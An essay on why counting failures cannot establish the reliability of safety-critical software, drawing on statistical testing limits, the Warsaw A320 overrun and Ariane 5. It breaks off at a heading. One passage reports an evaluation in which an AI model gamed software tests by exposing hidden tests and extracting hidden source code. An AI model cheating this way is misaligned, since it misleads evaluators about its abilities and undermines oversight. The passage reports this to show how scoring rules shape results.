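# Why a computational system's track record alone cannot show that it is reliable

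## What a track record is and what it leaves out

A computational system's track record is the set of successes and failures that people have observed while testing and using it. Some of these systems forecast, as weather models do, and others control machinery, as the software in a modern airliner does. When a wrong output could injure or kill someone, engineers call the use safety-critical, and somebody has to decide whether to rely on the system. That person usually asks first for a good track record, which is reasonable. But most records arrive as a single number, which omits much of what matters about the system's failures and so limits what the record can support.

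That number is the error rate, which is failures divided by uses, or by hours of operation, in a stated set of conditions. For a system that acts only occasionally, the natural unit is the demand, an occasion when the system has to act. The requirement for the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain was a failure probability of one in 1,000 per demand. Flight-control software runs continuously, so its requirements are stated per hour. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives one in a billion per flight hour as an example.

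### Faults, failures and chance

A failure is an occasion on which the system does not do what its users require. A fault is a defect that can cause failures when something triggers it, and it may be in the design, the code, the data or the specification (the statement of what the system is supposed to do). Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues describe how a fault leads to a failure in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A trigger activates the fault, which puts part of the system into a wrong internal state, and users see a failure if that state reaches the output. The paper calls the wrong internal state an "error", which is narrower than the everyday sense in "error rate".

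A fault can lie dormant for a very long time before something triggers it. Littlewood reprints figures that Adams published in 1984 on nine IBM software products. In each product, about a third of the faults were so obscure that a given one would be triggered roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

Engineers classify failures as random or systematic. A random failure happens by chance and may not recur under the same conditions, as when a relay sticks once and then works again. A systematic failure recurs whenever its triggering conditions do. Software failures are mostly systematic, because a program that gives the wrong answer to a particular input will give it again until someone fixes the fault. The repetition can be hard to see, since the trigger may include something obscure, such as what other programs on the same computer were doing at the time.

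Software doesn't wear out, break or suffer from its surroundings as hardware does, and its faults are there from the first day, so it is not obvious how it can have a failure rate. Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, start from this puzzle in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Taken by itself, a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and to that extent they call software reliability meaningless. But a program in use receives inputs in an order that nobody can predict, and some of those inputs trigger faults. An observer who sees only the outputs therefore sees failures arrive irregularly, much as they would from ageing hardware.

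Butler and Finelli turn this into a simple model. Suppose that each input has the same probability p of producing a failure. The probability of at least one failure in n inputs is then

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance p of failure on each input is one in 10,000, a run of 1,000 inputs has about a 10 percent chance of containing a failure, and a run of 10,000 has about a 63 percent chance. For a program that takes K inputs an hour for t hours, the chance of at least one failure is very close to 1 − e^(−Kpt), the curve that engineers use for components with a constant failure rate. This formula also converts a chance of failure per input into a chance of failure over a period of time. A program that reads ten inputs a second handles 360,000 of them in ten hours, so a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over those ten hours requires p to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. An error rate of "one in 10,000" could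 therefore be excellent or hopeless, depending on whether it is measured per input or per hour.

The p in the formula is the share of demands that bring an input on which the program fails. That share depends on both the program and its usage profile, which is how often each kind of input or condition occurs in a given use of the system. If the profile changes, p can change even if the code stays the same. This is why Littlewood insists that the reliability of a software product always means its reliability in a particular environment.

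He also thinks the labels "random" and "systematic" are misleading because they suggest that only random failures call for probabilities. A systematic failure happens whenever its trigger occurs, but when that will be is uncertain, so engineers need probabilities for both kinds. That seems right, and it means that both kinds are counted in the same error rate, so someone who has only the rate cannot tell which kind it includes.

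### Reliable but unsafe

Reliability is how rarely a system fails, and safety is how rarely it does harm. A landing at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 shows that a high level of one does not prove a high level of the other, though people often assume it does.

The aircraft was a Lufthansa Airbus A320. Its software controlled two devices that help to stop the aircraft after touchdown. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift, which presses the wheels onto the runway, and thrust reversers direct engine thrust forwards. Either would be dangerous in the air, so the software released them only when there was evidence that the aircraft was on the ground. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) sets out the conditions for each. The reversers needed enough weight on both main landing legs to compress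 the shock absorber in each. The spoilers needed either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides.

The crew came in fast because the tower had warned them of sudden changes in the wind, and they banked slightly against a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds neither condition held, so the software kept the spoilers and reversers shut, as its rule required. The wheel brakes, which worked on separate logic, took hold about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two people died.

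The braking logic was one of several causes, and may not have been the decisive one. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* describes how the crew overlooked a tailwind beyond the permitted limit, which their display showed, and tried to brake when they could have climbed away for another attempt. Three of the four main tyres had considerable wear, and the aircraft slid on standing water. The investigators calculated that at that speed, on that surface, the aircraft needed more runway than Warsaw had, so nobody can say that prompt spoilers would have saved it. The case shows only that for nine seconds the software met its specification without doing what the aircraft needed.

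In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson says that a component fails only when it does not meet its specified requirements, so software that causes harm while meeting them has not failed. She concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". In a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, she traces virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements, based on the hundreds of accidents she has examined over four decades. That is a large body of experience, but accident files don't include cases in which good requirements and sound code prevented an accident.

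Avižienis and colleagues would count the Warsaw landing as a failure, because by their definition a service also fails when its specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Their definition is more useful for judging a record because it treats a bad rule as a fault like any other, but it also makes the record harder to keep. An engineer who scores each landing against the written rule records Warsaw as a success, while one who scores it against the needs of the aircraft records a failure, so they get different error rates for the same software.

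Even a correctly scored count covers only part of what people want from a system. Avižienis and colleagues call a system dependable if it avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". An error rate measures how often failures occur, but not their severity, which is how much harm each one does.

### Two braking controllers

Imagine two controllers for emergency braking in cars, each of which fails on one demand in 10,000. Controller A's failures have many unrelated causes and occur in all weather and on all sorts of road, and each time the car still brakes, but late. Controller B fails every time the sun is low over a wet road, a condition present on one demand in 10,000, and the car does not brake.

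Over a million demands, each controller will fail about 100 times. If the demands are independent of one another, the probability of exactly k failures in n demands also follows the same binomial formula for both controllers, with the same p. A tester who records only the number of failures therefore cannot tell A from B, however long the test runs. Longer testing only improves the estimate of p, within limits that become severe when p has to be very small.

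A defender of track records could correctly point out that real demands are not independent. Wet evenings come in spells, so controller B's failures would cluster, and a tester who recorded the dates might notice. One who also recorded the light and the weather would notice sooner. A careful operator's notes can therefore reveal a pattern that a count of failures leaves out, but only after several failures. After 10,000 demands and one failure, the log for controller B contains a single collision, in low sun on a wet road. Nobody can tell from one entry whether the sun mattered, or the water, or the two together, or neither.

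Four questions about the controllers stay open for anyone who has only the rate.

*Where does the system fail?* Controller B never fails at midday and A sometimes does, so B is the better choice for someone who drives only then. But B is certain to fail on the first demand if the driver is heading towards the sunset after rain.

A track record that only counts failures leaves out how bad each one was. Braking too late, which may damage a bumper, counts as one failure, the same as not braking at all, which may kill someone.

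A track record leaves out why a system fails. If engineers find that glare from the wet surface blinds B's camera, they can add a radar, or warn the driver and hand back control whenever the glare appears. A's failures have no common cause, so no single repair would fix them all.

A track record can leave out whether failures happen together. If ten cars with controller B are in a line on the same wet road at sunset, all ten fail when they need to brake. If the cars had controller A instead and their failures were independent, the chance of all ten failing would be one in 10⁴⁰.

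### Why opacity makes results so attractive

Examining a controller's internal workings can show where and why it fails, and whether its copies will fail together, but with many computational systems nobody can do this completely. The standard term for this condition, epistemic opacity, comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing mainly about scientific simulations, most of which run so fast and involve so much calculation that no person or team can in practice reproduce or understand the whole process.

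Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, separate two obstacles within this definition. A person may have no access to the steps because the machine generates and discards them too quickly, or may have access to every step but not enough time to check them all. Both obstacles depend on the person. Someone who understands a computer's circuits can justify each step of a program that prints "hello world", but for most programs of scientific interest the justification would take too long for anyone.

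Julian Newman argued in 2015 that opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering, and that a program with a good modular structure is not opaque. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering also creates opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one part of a program from people working on another.

Judging by the Warsaw accident, both sides of this dispute may expect too much from being able to see inside a system. The A320's rule takes a few lines to state, and anyone who had read it with a one-wheeled touchdown in mind could have predicted the delay. Yet The Independent reported, while the inquiry was still under way, that investigators had found a "previously unknown" design problem in a system used on many airliners. Because the rule was readable, engineers could have found the fault before the accident, though evidently nobody did. They may not be able to do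 that with an essentially opaque system.

People still have to decide whether to use such systems. If belief in an output were justified only after someone had checked every step behind it, nobody could justifiably believe the results of a large simulation, and there would be little point in running one. Durán and Formanek therefore base the justification on the reliability of the process, a position they call computational reliabilism, and a history of success is one of the four sources of evidence they allow. A track record is also available to people who can't see the code. A regulator, an insurer or a car buyer can count collisions and compare the totals for different products. For controllers A and B, those totals would be equal.

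## How much a count of failures can show

Controllers A and B have the same failure rate, which a count of failures can at least estimate. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how many demands the tester has watched. Some safety-critical systems need failure rates so low that nobody can watch enough demands to estimate them well.

### From a clean record to a limit on the rate

Even a record with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero, because a system with a small chance p of failing on each demand may pass a test by luck. By Butler and Finelli's formula, the chance of at least one failure in n independent demands is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ.

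To get a limit on p from a clean record, the tester looks for the value of p at which so much luck becomes hard to believe. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 percent, so the tester solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

If the true p were higher than 3/n, more than 95 percent of tests of the same length would include a failure. Statisticians therefore say that the tester has 95 percent confidence that p is below 3/n. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. The formula also works for systems that run continuously, with hours in place of demands.

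Ten thousand hours without a failure therefore support a rate below about 3 in 10,000 per hour. A tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years, to support a rate of one in a billion per hour, which is Littlewood's example for flight control.

A system usually has to be several times more reliable than required to pass a test of the requirement. Each of the two braking controllers fails on one demand in 10,000. To show that the failure rate is no higher than that, a tester would need 30,000 demands without a failure, and either controller has only a 5 percent chance of achieving that. A single failure in n demands raises the limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

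### What one in a billion would take

Butler and Finelli worked with an even stricter requirement, a chance of failure of at most one in a billion over ten hours, or about one in 10 billion per hour. They asked how long, on average, a system that only just met this requirement would run in testing before it first failed. Engineers can shorten the wait by testing several copies at once.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
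|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. Even these test times are too short for a sound result, because a tester who stops at the first failure runs a large risk of rejecting a good system or accepting a bad one.

There is a sensible reason to require a failure rate as low as one in a billion per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, apply this rate to a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years and get about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure. Each aircraft also carries many critical systems.

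Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly. Each input is a chance to fail, and flight-control software takes ten or more a second. If testers can try ten inputs a second on a system that receives only one a minute in use, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 1,900 years. It falls to 1.32 years if the system receives one input a day, and to 16 days if it receives one a month.

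They treat this exception as minor. Engineers can't choose how often a system receives inputs, slow systems usually take longer to process each one, and somebody has to check every answer, which may take longer than computing it. They also place such systems outside their subject, real-time control. But a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor may have to act only once a year, so the exception covers some of the most important safety systems.

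### Testing and repairing

Developers normally repair each fault they find and carry on testing, so the gaps between failures tend to grow. Statisticians fit a curve, called a reliability growth model, to those gaps to predict the failure rate of the latest version without waiting for it to fail. If this worked at extreme levels of reliability, it would remove the need for thousands of years of testing.

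Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from data that Nagel and Skrivan had collected from six programs. In one program, A1, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line. Butler and Finelli extended the line until it reached the required 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, and found that testers would have to remove 23 faults. The last of these would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it at ten inputs a second would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

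Even that depends on a generous assumption, since a line through six points has to hold for another eleven powers of ten.

Littlewood and Strigini found similarly diminishing returns in the testing of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the program's total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times. Their explanation is that faults which cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so developers remove them first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so each takes a long time to find and removing it makes little difference. Adams's figures for IBM, which include a large share of very obscure faults, fit this explanation well.

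A repair can also introduce a new fault. Most growth models assume that repairs are perfect, or average out the bad ones. Littlewood and Strigini think this is unacceptable for safety-critical software because there is no limit to how much a bad repair can raise the failure rate. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by it, which is the kind of evidence the 3/n formula assumes.

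### What a clean period implies about the next one

A 95 percent confidence limit describes how often a testing method would mislead people who used it repeatedly. Someone who has to rely on the system tomorrow would rather know the chance that it will work then. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that chance with Bayesian statistics, in which a probability expresses how strongly a person believes something and evidence changes it by a fixed rule.

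Suppose that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and that the observer began by treating every possible failure rate as equally plausible. At a failure rate of λ, the chance of t₀ clean hours is e^(−λt₀), so high rates lose plausibility quickly as the clean hours add up. The chance of a further t clean hours is e^(−λt). Its average over all the rates, weighted by how plausible each one now is, comes to

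t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 10,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 91 percent chance of running for another 1,000 hours without one, a 50 percent chance of running for another 10,000, and a 10 percent chance of running for another 90,000. An observer can give it a 50 percent chance of running for another billion hours without a failure only after seeing it do so for a billion.

Engineers who have built similar software before don't start out ignorant, and the method allows for this by letting the observer start with a stronger belief. But Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to end up with an even chance of a million hours without failure must essentially hold that belief before the test begins. The test then adds almost nothing, so the belief needs support from evidence other than the record.

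Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods lead to similar conclusions. For an observer who starts out ignorant, the Bayesian method gives a 95 percent probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, the same limit as before. With other starting beliefs, the two methods usually agree to within a factor of ten, unless those beliefs are very strong.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at their argument and thought it still valid. Requirements had become stricter in the meantime. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for Sizewell B. (The Sizewell figure must include the plant's hard-wired backup, because the software-based part had to meet only one in 1,000.)

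Cheap, fast computers could now run enormous numbers of simulated tests, so the number of tests mattered less, and the main doubt was whether the simulation and the program that marked the answers were correct. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected a common misreading of their work, that nobody could demonstrate a failure rate below a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had never claimed such a limit, and they called it absurd to apply the same one to a few lines of code in a reactor and to a national air traffic control system.

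### What the formulas assume

The formulas hold only if the demands are independent, so that the outcome of one does not affect the next. The system also has to stay unchanged, the demands in the record have to represent those it will meet later, and somebody has to notice every failure.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that most software breaks these assumptions and that the formulas give people false confidence. They would rely mainly on formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a program. Tudor's company develops a tool for formal methods.

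One of their examples is a program that adds one to a counter every time it runs. When the counter passes 65,535, it returns to zero and the program gives a wrong answer. A tester who watches 65,535 correct runs can apply the 3/n formula and claim a failure rate below one in 21,000, even though the next run is certain to fail. In another example, a program can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020.

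Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that neither example is a proper use of the method. A Bernoulli process is a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success, like repeated tosses of the same coin. The runs of the counting program are not independent, because each one changes the counter for the next. An engineer who wanted to count them as trials would make the program reset its memory before each run, as good programmers often do. In the leap-year example, the date is an input, and a tester who has never tried 29 February has no basis for confidence about it.

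Ladkin is right about the mathematics, and Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple interlock with no memory. But to apply the reply, a tester has to know that the counter and the date matter, which requires knowing how the program works. The people who most want to rely on a track record often can't inspect the program.

In Butler and Finelli's table, ten copies that run for a year count the same as one copy that runs for ten years. But Daniels and Tudor point out that running a million copies for an hour each gives no confidence that a copy will run for two hours. The hour-long runs would never reveal a counter that overflows after 90 minutes, for example.

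### What an update does to the record

The numbers apply only to the version tested. Daniels and Tudor say that testers have to start again after any change to the software, unless they can justify keeping the old data. They compare a program that has run for 10,000 hours without a failure with one that failed ten times in 10,000 hours and had all the faults repaired. Neither now has a known fault, but they would expect more failures only from the repaired program.

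Frequent updates therefore keep a record short. If one copy of a program runs day and night and receives an update every 30 days, no version runs for more than 720 hours. That supports a failure rate below about 4 in 1,000 per hour, however many years the product has been in service. A developer may be able to include the earlier hours by showing that an update affected nothing important, but the count of failures can't show that; it takes an argument about the code.

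### "Proven in use"

Companies often want to reuse software that has worked for years elsewhere, and they offer its history as evidence that it is "proven in use". *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a typical case. A client wants to run critical software on an existing operating system and has logs of about 100 million hours in which the relevant function never failed. To claim a failure rate below one in 10 million per hour with 95 percent confidence, the client needs only 30 million hours without a failure.

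Ladkin and Littlewood reject the calculation. An operating system stores data as it runs, so its behaviour at noon can depend on what happened at nine. Only a whole run, from start-up to shut-down, could plausibly count as one trial, with everything the system received during the run treated as a single enormous input. Such an input hardly ever occurs twice, so the logs cover a tiny part of what could happen, and nobody can show that future use will bring the same mix of inputs. Even whole runs may not be independent. Linux deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to supply a starting value for random numbers, so some data from one run remains in the next.

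The 100 million good hours are a sound reason to expect the operating system to keep working for users like those in the logs. But they don't justify the number the client wants to present to an assessor.

The new use can also differ from the old in a way that nobody thinks to mention. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. This mode gives engineers access to the software's internal data and interrupts its normal work. The supplier's records will usually leave it out, because nobody regards it as ordinary use. The software will fail whenever the new application happens to produce that combination of inputs.

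Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the mixture of inputs in the new use has to be identical to the one in the record. That seems stricter than necessary for modest claims. If one demand in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the record, the failure rate can rise by at most about one in 1,000. An increase of that size hardly matters if the required failure rate is one in 10, but it would far exceed a requirement of one in a million.

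Another of their cases supports Daniels and Tudor's worry about hidden inputs. The developer of a moderately critical program assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS. The program did not need location data, and the developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. No log of its past performance would have included GPS reception as a condition of use, since even its developer didn't know that it was one.

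Ladkin and Littlewood also require that every failure be detected, and they warn that one failure can hide another. If users notice only half of a system's failures, a clean record of n demands supports a limit of 6/n, not 3/n. To make this correction, users would have to know what proportion of failures they notice, and the record doesn't include the ones they missed.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

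Engineers have to decide what a failure is before they can count failures, and the Warsaw landing showed that two careful engineers may disagree. Ladkin and Littlewood give a simpler example. A faulty sensor in a chemical plant reports a sudden rise in temperature, and the safety system should respond by opening a relief valve, but it doesn't. Nothing dangerous happens, because the temperature never rose. An engineer would include this case when counting every time the safety system fails to act, but not when counting only dangerous failures.

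The choice of what to count as a failure affects how impressive a record looks. Daniels and Tudor support the existing rules for aircraft software by citing nearly 30 years of service in which no airliner on a passenger flight was destroyed because such software failed to implement its requirements correctly. That is remarkable, given that about 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote. But the record leaves out accidents in which the requirements were wrong. Daniels and Tudor list several of these, including Warsaw and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

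Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, agree that the service record is extraordinarily impressive, but reply that it became available only after massive use, whereas a regulator has to decide before a new aircraft type enters service. They also point out that an appeal to 30 years of experience is itself a vague statistical argument.

A June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how far a single scoring decision can move a result (METR, 2026). METR gives models software tasks and estimates a "50 percent time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR calculates this figure from successes and failures, though it is not an error rate. There were more than 100 tasks, which take people from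 a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that Sol sometimes made intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in one case extracted hidden source code with information about the expected answer.

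METR usually counts a run with cheating as a failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Another way of scoring the runs gave 71 hours. Counting the cheating runs as successes gave over 270 hours, about 24 times the lowest figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR does not consider any of these figures reliable.

METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is sensible for anyone who wants the task done as set, since a program that passes its tests only because the model has seen them may not work. But METR can apply the rule only to cheating it detects, so it counted any cheating it missed as success.

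### Where counting works

Counting failures is still useful because many safety requirements are modest. Sizewell B's software was allowed one failure in 1,000 demands. Under the formula, only 3,000 demands without a failure are enough to show this with 95 percent confidence, or 4,600 with 99 percent. Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated the figure with high confidence. The formula's assumptions are also plausible for a reactor. Demands may come a year apart, so one is unlikely to affect the next, and there are good reasons to think the chance of failure stays roughly constant for some time.

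In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can miss real dangers if they don't estimate how often software fails. Ashmore worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. His example is a system in which software and a mechanical part back each other up, while a third part has no backup. The mechanical part has a failure rate of one in 100, and the part without a backup has a rate of one in 100,000. Engineers often assume an absurdly low rate for the software, such as 10⁻³¹. The part without a backup then looks like the main danger, so they spend their effort on it. If the software's real rate is one in 100 and the failures are independent, the software and the mechanical part will fail together one time in 10,000. That is ten times as often as the part without a backup, so the engineers should have worked on the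 pair instead.

Ashmore's team built an automatic test system for a control algorithm already in service. The system ran 320 tests a second on each processor core of ordinary hardware. At that speed, a machine with 32 cores could run 4.61 million tests in less than eight minutes. If none of them failed, the result would support a failure rate of at most one in a million with 99 percent confidence.

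Testers can do without statistics for some small programs. Ashmore considers a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags as input. One machine could try all of the roughly 134 million possible inputs within a day. If the program keeps no memory between runs, the testers then know how it responds to every input. When testers can't try every input, they may still be able to try every one that calls for a safety action, provided that they also consider the harm that action could do at the wrong time.

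Ashmore acknowledges that real-time software would still need 4.61 million hours for the equivalent claim per hour, and that testers need a trustworthy way to check millions of answers. But he leaves aside the possibility that the requirements are wrong, which is a large omission. For example, if engineers had tried every possible input to the Warsaw braking logic and compared the results with its written rule, they would have found no failures.

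### Whether the rate has to be so low

Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing cannot show extreme reliability and asks whether aircraft need it. If each of 100 critical systems on an airliner had a catastrophic failure rate of one in 10,000 per hour, about the lowest that engineers often think they can demonstrate, there would be about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number of airliner accidents, from all causes, was around 40, so aircraft software is clearly far more reliable than its tests can prove.

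Bishop thinks a regulator could take two further facts into account before a system enters service. Most dangerous software failures don't cause an accident, because pilots or backup systems step in, and engineers repair faults once they have seen them. Suppose that each failure gives engineers a chance p_fix of finding and removing the fault behind it. On average the fault then causes 1/p_fix failures across the whole fleet before it disappears. With N dangerous faults, and a chance p_acc that a failure leads to an accident, the expected number of accidents over the life of the fleet is at most

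N × p_acc / p_fix

The failure rate does not appear in this formula, so nobody has to measure it. In Bishop's example there is one dangerous fault, engineers have a one-in-ten chance of removing it after each failure, and one failure in 1,000 causes an accident. The expected totals for the fleet are then ten failures and 0.01 accidents. This assumes that the airlines ground every aircraft while engineers work on the fault. If the fleet keeps flying and each repair takes three months, the failure rate matters again, but at one failure in 10,000 hours the expected number of accidents rises only to 0.021. Over five years of sales that is about 1.3 accidents per billion hours, close to the usual requirement. Without repairs the rate would be 100 per billion hours.

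The argument's weakness is its inputs. Bishop calls his figures estimates, and if there are ten dangerous faults, the bound is ten times as high. The model also assumes that repairs introduce no new faults, an assumption that Littlewood and Strigini had warned against. People who fly in the first years, before engineers have found the faults, face more risk than those who fly later. Bishop acknowledged that no regulator accepted this kind of argument at the time, and suggested it as support for a claim that the critical code has no faults. The argument does show why a repair that restarts the tester's count can still be good for passengers, since the count concerns the failure rate of one version and Bishop's formula concerns accidents over the life of the whole fleet.

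### Counting miles

The same arithmetic became more widely known through driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, concluded that developers could not show by test-driving alone that their cars were safe enough before selling them. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that driverless cars did no worse. That distance is 3 divided by the death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover it. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, the developer would have to observe nearly 100 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

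At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. The calculation was correct, but the fleet of 100 cars was only an example and is now out of date. One participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on an engineering mailing list, asked why anyone should assume so few cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

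Waymo, an American driverless-taxi company, announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven more than 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. A record of that length with no deaths would support a death rate below 3 per 100 million miles, a limit nearly three times the human rate. Injuries are far more common, at about 77 per 100 million miles for human drivers in 2013, so the same mileage is enough to estimate a similar injury rate to within about 22 percent. These figures apply to a system that stayed the same for all 100 million miles. Each software update divides the record into shorter ones, unless the company can show that the earlier miles are still evidence about the updated system.

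## Where a system fails

A system's failure rate can change with its usage profile, even without updates. The inputs that trigger a fault usually have something in common, such as a value above some limit or a wet road under a low sun, so engineers can picture them as a region of the system's possible inputs. If the system fails on every input in that region and on no others, its failure rate is the probability that an input falls in the region.

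### The same software in a new use

Suppose that in the program's old use, one demand in a million falls inside the region, so the failure rate is one in a million. A new customer then installs an identical copy in a place where one demand in 1,000 falls inside the region. The failure rate there is one in 1,000, which is a thousand times higher.

The old record may not warn a tester of this. A tester who watches a million demands in the old use has a 37 percent chance of seeing no failure. The new customer has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure in the first 1,000 demands.

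Real systems meet many kinds of condition and may fail only some of the time in each. The overall rate is then a weighted sum:

p = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + q₃f₃ + …

Each q is the share of demands of a given kind, so the q's together are the usage profile. Each f is the chance that the system fails on a demand of that kind. When people put unchanged software to a new use, the q's change and the f's stay the same. Someone who knew every f could work out the failure rate for any new mix of these kinds of demand without running another test.

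A record measures f worst for the conditions that it rarely includes. By the 3/n formula, ten million demands without a failure support an overall failure rate below 3 in 10 million. But if only ten of those demands fell inside the region, the record rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure chances above 26 percent there. If the new use enters the region once in 1,000 demands, a failure rate of one in 3,900 would still be consistent with the record. That is more than 800 times the limit that the tester could claim for the old use.

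### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The failure began in the inertial reference system, which measures which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. The system was almost the same as the one on the older Ariane 4, particularly in its software, which had worked well there. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs the failure from flight data, the wreckage and the code.

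Before lift-off, part of the software aligned the unit by working out which way was down and which way was north. This calculation is meaningless once the rocket moves, but on Ariane 4 the software kept running it for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had asked for this more than ten years earlier so that, if the countdown stopped in the last few seconds, they could restart it without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

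The alignment code calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. It then converted the number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 4 could not gain enough horizontal speed in its first 40 seconds of flight for the number to reach that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as quickly, and the number became too large to convert about 30 seconds after lift-off.

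The unit shut down its processor, as the specification required after any error of this kind. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had stopped a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had never happened. The rocket turned sharply, the boosters tore away from the main stage, and the self-destruct system fired.

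In the formula, q for this region was zero on Ariane 4 and one on any Ariane 5 that flew the new trajectory. Ariane 4 flights could not have revealed the fault, however many succeeded, because none could enter the region.

The engineers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables whose conversion could fail and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent, and because they reasoned that those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That reasoning was correct for the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check it, and the project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

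Tests that included Ariane 5's trajectory could have exposed the fault. The unit passed environmental tests that exceeded Ariane 5's requirements, but nobody tested it with the new countdown and flight path. When engineers simulated whole flights, they replaced the two units with software that imitated them, partly because they considered the real ones already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

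Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, counts "all testing on Ariane 5" among the occasions when the unit worked properly. The unit did pass those tests, but they never covered the conditions in which it later failed. Durán also classes the accident as a miscalculation. The classification scheme, based on remarks by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, separates miscalculations from unsuitable methods and from changes in the environment. A change in the environment seems at least as good a description, because the same line of code had been harmless on every Ariane 4.

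### One flight plan in 15 million

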